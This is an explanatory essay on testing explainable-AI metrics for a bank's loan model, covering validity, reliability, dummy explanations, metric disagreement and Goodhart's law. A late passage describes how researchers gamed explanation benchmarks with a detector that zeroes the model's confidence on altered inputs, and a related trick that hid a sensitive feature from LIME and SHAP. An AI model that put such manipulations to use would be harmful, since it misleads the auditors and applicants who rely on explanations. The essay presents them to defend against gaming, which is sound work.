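A reader who can't follow a formula will rely on its name. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi, 2021) proposed a set of computed scores for LIME and SHAP. According to the published referees' reports (PeerJ, 2021), the manuscript used "interpretability" for the length of an explanation. One referee objected that length is only a small element of what the field studies under that word, and strongly suggested a narrower term.

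The published article calls this score "conciseness" and defines it as the maximum number of features with non-zero weights that the explanation keeps. The change of name matters because LIME's users choose that number in advance. Under the old name, "interpretability", they could have made LIME count as more interpretable just by choosing a smaller number.

The same referee objected to two more names. "Fidelity" usually covers the correctness of an explanation in general, so the article now uses "local fidelity" for how well the simple model matches the complex one near a single case. In other work, "stability" means that an explanation changes little when the input changes slightly. Amparore and colleagues were measuring whether a method gives the same explanation when run again on the same input, so they renamed their measure "reiteration similarity". The new name is clumsy, but readers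 are unlikely to mistake it for something else. The referee also asked whether two of the scores were on comparable scales, because the manuscript drew a conclusion from one being higher than the other.

Using the same name for a different formula causes similar trouble. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) compared highlighted words with highlighted sentences and reported accuracy, time and the information transfer rate. Unlike Schmidt and Biessmann, they calculated that rate from the true labels instead of the model's outputs. This was reasonable because their models were almost always right, so both methods would give nearly the same rate. With a model that is right 87% of the time, the rates would no longer be so close, and two tables headed "information transfer rate" could rank the same explanations differently.

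The bank can avoid most of this by naming a score after what people did. "Model decisions predicted correctly" is longer than "interpretability score" but much harder to misread.

### One number or several

A single figure is easy to compare and remember. Hyrup and colleagues penalise metrics that produce several values, because the user has to interpret each one and work out how they change together. But combining values can hide weaknesses, as their own rating system shows. They grade a privacy metric from 1 to 4 on sixteen points and take the plain average. A metric with the lowest grade on all four points about representing privacy accurately, and the highest grade on the other twelve, would average 3.25, which is above "good". For a thorough investigation, they recommend looking at all sixteen grades.

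The nutrition label proposed in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* keeps its four properties separate because different people need different things from an explanation. In the paper's example, a self-driving car hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know that it hit the wall to save a life, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage. The paper therefore sets out an ideal profile for each audience, with high faithfulness for developers and regulators and medium faithfulness for users who work with the system.

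For people affected by a decision, the table lists confidence as the purpose of an explanation and low faithfulness as ideal. This is hard to accept, because a refused applicant who gets a reassuring but inaccurate letter may spend a year fixing the wrong thing, and the same paper warns against systems that people trust without good reason. She may need less detail than a developer, which the label records separately as elaborateness, but her explanation should still be accurate. The profiles also consist mostly of words such as "high" and "domain features", so the bank would still have to choose a measurement for each line.

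A reasonable compromise is to put the figure most relevant to the decision first, and the few others that could change the decision directly below it. For the choice between methods A and B, that might mean reporting errors first and time second.

### The same result for three readers

Method A's invented result can be written in at least three ways, assuming 290 independent answers in each group:

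| Reader | Report |
|---|---|
| Engineer | Task: predict approve or refuse, half of each. Accuracy 80% with method A, 70% with no explanation, 50% from guessing. Difference 10 points, 95% interval 3 to 17. Average time 12 seconds against 10. |
| Manager | Of every 100 model decisions, officers predict about 80 correctly with the explanations and 70 without. The real gain could be as small as 3 or as large as 17. Each answer takes two seconds longer. |
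| Refused applicant | The bank tested these explanations on its loan officers. They predicted 8 of the system's decisions in 10 with them and 7 in 10 without. The bank has not tested whether they help applicants. |

The manager needs the range even though it complicates her version. If she had decided beforehand to pay for the explanations only for a gain of at least five in a hundred, the test has not settled whether the gain is large enough, and reporting only "80 instead of 70" would hide that. The applicant's version is the least flattering because the bank has no result about people like her. A shorter version, such as "Our explanations are 80% clear", would be false.

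The two plain versions can be this short only if a full report is available to anyone who asks. It should state:

- **Task:** what people had to do, with which model, and how many answers they could choose from.
- **Baseline:** how people did without explanations, and what guessing would score.
- **Raw values:** accuracy and time for each group, with the number of people and answers, before any ratio.
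- **Interval:** the range for the figure that the report leads with.
- **Audience:** who took part and whom the explanations are meant for, especially if these are different people.

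## Checking the metric before relying on it

A regulator who has the bank's full report can redo the arithmetic or calculate a different ratio. She still can't tell whether the score is valid, meaning that it measures the property it is named after, or reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results. None of the four requirements covers validity or reliability.

### Validity and reliability

A metric must be reliable to be valid, but reliability is not enough. For example, everyone who counts the words in a refusal letter gets the same number, but that number doesn't measure whether applicants understand the letter.

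Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, adapted a test of reliability from psychology. They treat each picture as an examiner who ranks the explanation methods by their scores, and they measure how well the examiners agree with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means the ranking is the same for every picture, and 0 means the rankings are random. Suppose the bank calculates a deletion score for SHAP and LIME on 100 applications, and SHAP does better on 80. Two applications picked at random will have different winners 32% of the time, compared with 50% if the winners were random, so alpha is 1 − 0.32 ÷ 0.50 = 0.36. To reach 0.8, SHAP would have to win on about 95 applications. The bank could still reasonably choose SHAP for everyone, since it wins on 80% of applications. But if one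 applicant disputes her refusal, the overall result is a poor guide to which method explains her case better.

Tomsett and colleagues tested fidelity scores on a classifier of small photographs, using four explanation methods and an edge detector for comparison. They found that the scores could be unreliable for individual maps and did not measure the same kind of fidelity.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) got more consistent rankings from a different score in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*. They arranged four photographs in a grid, two from a target class such as tabby cats and two from other classes. The score is the share of a map's positive attribution that falls on the target photographs. With the ResNet50 network, alpha was 0.88 for grids of cats and sports cars and 0.71 for grids drawn from all of ImageNet. With the smaller VGG11, alpha never reached 0.6. The bank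 therefore can't rely on a published alpha and has to calculate one for its own model.

Validity is harder to test, because a direct test requires explanations that are known to be correct. One way to get them is to write a model by hand. The bank could write a formula that adds ten points of risk for each missed payment and ignores income, then score two lists, one that describes the formula correctly and one that blames income. If the false list scores higher, the metric does not measure fidelity. Passing this test is weaker evidence that it does. Tomsett and colleagues also tried using pictures generated by rules, so that they would know the correct maps, but this worked only with very simple models, and the results did not indicate what they would find with complex ones.

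Another way to check a metric is to try it on cases where the score ought to be high or low. Fresz and colleagues made grids from two similar breeds of mountain dog, which they expected the networks to confuse. A valid score should be lower for these grids than for grids of cats and cars, and it was. Similarly, in a test on people, the analysts who built the loan model should do better than new officers on what-if questions. If they don't, the questions are probably flawed.

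A metric can pass all these tests and still reward a useless explanation. Fresz and colleagues point out that a method that marked a single pixel could get a perfect score on their metric. If the pixel is on a cat, 100% of the attribution is in the right place, but nobody learns anything about the model from one pixel. Checking alpha would not reveal the problem, because the method would get the top score on every grid. The bank would have the same problem if it scored letters by the share of listed features that really affected the decision, since a letter that mentioned only missed payments would get a perfect score.

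### Scoring worthless explanations

In the dummy test, the evaluator uses the metric to score explanations known to be worthless along with real ones, and checks whether the worthless ones rank last. Studies with people use placebo explanations for a similar purpose.

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) ran this test on 14 computed scores in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*. They applied the scores to nine real methods and three dummies that don't use the model: a map of random values, a filter that traces edges, and a blob in the middle of the picture. They used 2,000 ImageNet pictures with two networks and 2,000 smaller pictures with a third.

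They also measured how similarly two scores rank the methods, using Kendall's tau. Without ties, tau is the share of method pairs that both scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.9 therefore means the scores order 95% of pairs the same way.

| Property | Scores | Highest agreement between two scores | Surprising results for dummies |
|---|---|---|---|
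| Conciseness | 3 | 0.94 to 1.0 | None |
| Stability when the picture changes slightly | 3 | 0.88 to 1.0 | One score put the edge filter among the best |
| Change when the model or class is randomised | 2 | 0.53 to 0.76 | The random map did well because it always changes |
| Fidelity | 6 | No pair agreed significantly in all three settings | Random maps and blobs sometimes ranked high |

A dummy doesn't have to rank last on every property. The blob never changes, so it should rank first for stability. All three dummies should rank low for fidelity, but none of the six scores ranked all three low in every setting. Pixel flipping, also called deletion, ranked the random map well with ResNet-50. Another score ranked the blob best on one set of pictures and worst on the other.

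The blob's success may be partly justified, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle and a blob there may cover pixels that matter. This doesn't explain the random map's success. Deleting scattered pixels leaves a speckled picture unlike the model's training images, which probably lowers the model's confidence regardless of which pixels are missing.

Deletion scores depend on what replaces the missing pixels, so Stassin and colleagues tried black, white and two kinds of random value. For pixel flipping, changing the replacement sometimes gave a tau below 0.2, meaning that at least 40% of pairs of methods swapped places. For one fidelity score that removes whole patches, tau stayed above 0.85 throughout. The researchers recommend trying several replacement values. For the bank, this means replacing an applicant's missed payments with the average, with zero and with another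 applicant's figure. If the winning method changes, the result depends more on the replacement value than on the explanations.

Dummy explanations are easy to make for loan applications. One is the SHAP list with its contributions shuffled among the features. With three features, a shuffled list has the right order one time in six, so the bank should compare averages over many applications. Another dummy gives every applicant the same list. It will be perfectly stable, and may have some fidelity if missed payments matter in most cases, but it should score lower than any method that takes account of the individual.

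### When metrics disagree about the best method

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of metric matters. Their benchmark, LATEC, applies 20 metrics to 17 explanation methods across several models and datasets, 7,560 combinations in total. The data are photographs and scans, three-dimensional medical images, and point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space.

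Of the eleven metrics that measure fidelity, three ranked one method for explaining transformers (a type of neural network) first on images, and a fourth ranked it last. The method came first on pixel flipping and sixth on deletion, which Stassin and colleagues treat as two names for the same score. The implementations presumably differ. Someone could therefore make this method look good or bad by choosing the metric.

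To see how common such disagreement is, Klein and colleagues tested whether the ranks that different metrics gave a method varied less than random ranks would. On pictures, they did in only about 27% of cases for four of the methods. For three others, including Kernel SHAP and Expected Gradients, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases. The tests may have missed some agreement because each used only three to eleven ranks.

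Expected Gradients and Kernel SHAP are both versions of SHAP, but they performed very differently. Expected Gradients was among the best for fidelity and stability, while Kernel SHAP had a median fidelity rank of 15 out of 17 on pictures and 7 out of 14 on point clouds, which have fewer dimensions. The benchmark included no tables of data like the bank's loan applications, so the bank can't use these ranks to choose a method, but it can at least record which version of SHAP it tested.

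The three complexity metrics almost always agreed, but Klein and colleagues doubt that they are valid. Each metric treats every pixel separately, so a few scattered dots count as simpler than one compact region. The metrics ranked Grad-CAM's compact maps near the bottom, although the researchers would have judged those maps more focused and less noisy than most. More metrics of this kind would have increased the agreement without improving the measurement.

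Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics and keeping the disagreement visible:

1. Calculate the median score for each method on each metric, model and dataset.
2. Average those medians over the models and datasets, and rank the methods separately for each metric.
3. Report each method's mean and median rank, together with the standard deviation of its ranks.
4. Look at the individual metrics, especially where the standard deviation is large.

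Converting scores to ranks before averaging prevents a metric with large numbers from dominating the result. The standard deviation of the ranks distinguishes a method that every metric ranks seventh from one that half of them rank first and half rank thirteenth. Averaging ranks is better than choosing one metric, but if several metrics favour random maps, the average will preserve that fault. LATEC also compares methods only with one another and includes no dummies, so it can't show whether even the top-ranked method is faithful. An evaluator who follows its recommendations should add a few dummies.

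The two studies' findings also differ on how well rankings generalize. Stassin and colleagues found that fidelity rankings varied greatly between models and datasets. Klein and colleagues found that rankings were usually consistent as long as the type of data stayed the same. Their rankings combine more metrics, which may have reduced some of the variation.

### What the field has and what it lacks

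In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) compiled the most complete inventory of computed scores. They found 362 publications that introduced a score or a variant of one, and sorted more than 400 scores into 41 groups. Eighteen groups directly measure fidelity. Only two measure consistency (whether a method gives the same explanation when rerun), and one measures how much computation a method needs.

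The inventory lists many metrics, but few come with a threshold for a good explanation. Researchers also have no agreed rules for when to use each metric or how to combine several. Dembinsky and colleagues describe the metrics without testing them, and leave it to future work to examine when the metrics agree or contradict one another. Their last database search was in January 2025, so newer metrics are missing.

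Coverage is also uneven. Twenty-five groups suit feature attributions, but the researchers found published support for using only two on explanations in ordinary language. They think another 15 could be adapted, though nobody has shown that these would work. The gap matters because many people now get their explanations from language models.

Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that anyone choosing a metric today start with the type of explanation and the property that matters most, then use several complementary scores with different settings. Where no threshold exists, they recommend comparing the result with that of a naive or random explanation. This is also the cheapest check for the bank, because it needs no new participants.

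### Once the score picks the winner

Yoskovitz's most important requirement, that a metric should change behaviour, has a drawback. If the bank buys whichever explanation method scores highest, developers have a reason to build methods that score high. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

A score can stop tracking quality even if nobody cheats. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) points out that a score may predict quality well among today's methods but lose that link once developers design new methods mainly to raise it, because the old methods no longer represent the new ones. In a small example, Kazmierczak and colleagues' tuned version of RISE lost fidelity on one picture as its predicted rating rose. Dembinsky and colleagues note a related circularity in methods that search for a small, plausible change to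 the input. Scoring these methods on how small and plausible the change is mostly shows that the search worked.

Deliberate gaming can distort a metric much more. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised fidelity scores for explanations that highlight words in a text, without changing the highlighted words or the model's predictions. One score, comprehensiveness, is the drop in the model's confidence when the highlighted words are removed. If its confidence that a film review is positive falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the score is 0.3.

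The researchers added a detector that checks whether a text is complete. If it is, the original model answers as usual. If the highlighted words are missing, the program reports a confidence of zero, which raises the score to 0.7. On film reviews, the detector raised one method's average score from 0.18 to 0.89. It also raised the score for randomly chosen words from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the detector.

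This demonstration shows that the manipulation is possible but doesn't measure how common it is. The manipulation requires control over the model, so a bank that scores explanations of its own model is fairly safe, but one that buys the model and the explanations from the same vendor is not. Hsia and colleagues cite earlier work in which a similar trick stopped LIME and SHAP from reporting a sensitive feature as the most important. A lender could use that trick to hide discrimination.

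*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) describes several ways targets go wrong. One is that a correlation weakens at the extremes. Height correlates with skill at basketball, but the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest. Another is that people get rewarded for something that doesn't cause the desired result. If a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more and starts grading them on how many they ask, she will get more questions but not necessarily more learning. Similarly, if officers do better with short lists and the bank starts choosing methods by list length, developers may shorten the lists by dropping features that mattered.

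His remedies include imagining in advance how people could game a metric, using several measures, keeping details secret, randomising, and replacing a contest with a fixed standard. He warns that extra measures don't help if people can exploit them all in the same way. Hsia and colleagues' detector, for example, also raised a second score that tests the highlighted words on their own. Two of the other remedies would suit the bank's deletion score.

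The bank can tell vendors that it will measure fidelity by removing features, but wait until they have submitted their methods before choosing the applications and replacement values at random. Vendors then cannot tune a method to one replacement value. Using values from real applicants also makes the altered applications harder for a detector to recognise, though probably not impossible. Manheim notes that secrets leak over time and that randomisation can seem unfair. The bank should therefore publish the procedure beforehand and its selections afterwards, and use new applications each time.

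The bank can require each method to beat a shuffled list by a fixed margin on the deletion score, and then choose among those that pass by how well officers answer what-if questions. A vendor then gains nothing by raising its deletion score beyond the required margin. However, people may do only enough to pass. In one of Manheim's examples, airlines had to keep their crews' logged hours under a legal maximum, and then tried to schedule crews as close to it as possible. Officers' answers also become the new target, so the bank needs new questions for every round.

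### A checklist

*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a standard form for publishing a metric. The form covers the property the metric is meant to measure, the settings in which the results hold, and the validation evidence, including correlations with related metrics. If the metrics diverge, the form should state which property takes priority for the intended use and why. A bank that finds all this published can skip some of the work below, but it should still run steps 2 to 4 on its own model.

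The checks that take the least effort come first, and a metric that fails step 2 or step 5 isn't worth pursuing. For metrics based on people's answers, step 2 uses a placebo instead of the dummy, step 3 changes the questions instead of the settings, and step 4 uses a second group of people instead of the second half of the applications.

| Step | What to test | What counts as failure | What to do then |
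|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask a colleague to invent a useless explanation that would score well | She finds one, such as a single pixel or a one-item list | Change the formula, or add a score on which that explanation does badly |
| 2 | Score shuffled and fixed explanations beside the real ones | A shuffled explanation does as well as a real one, within the margin of error | Check the real method on a hand-written model; if it is faithful there, drop the metric |
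| 3 | Change the replacement value and other settings | A different method wins | Report every setting, and treat the methods as tied unless there is a good reason to prefer one setting |
| 4 | Split the applications at random into two halves | The halves have different winners | Add applications; if the winner still changes, treat the methods as tied |
| 5 | Score true and false explanations of a hand-written model | The false explanation scores higher | Drop the metric |
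| 6 | Compare the result with another metric for the same property | The metrics favour different methods | Find out why, and state which metric matters for this decision |
| 7 | Give officers the best-scoring and worst-scoring methods and ask what-if questions | The better score doesn't go with better answers | Use the score only as a check on fidelity, and choose by the answers |
| 8 | Repeat steps 2 and 7 on a fixed date, and whenever the model or vendor changes | Scores have risen but officers' answers have not improved | Suspect tuning, draw new test cases, and replace the metric if the gap remains |
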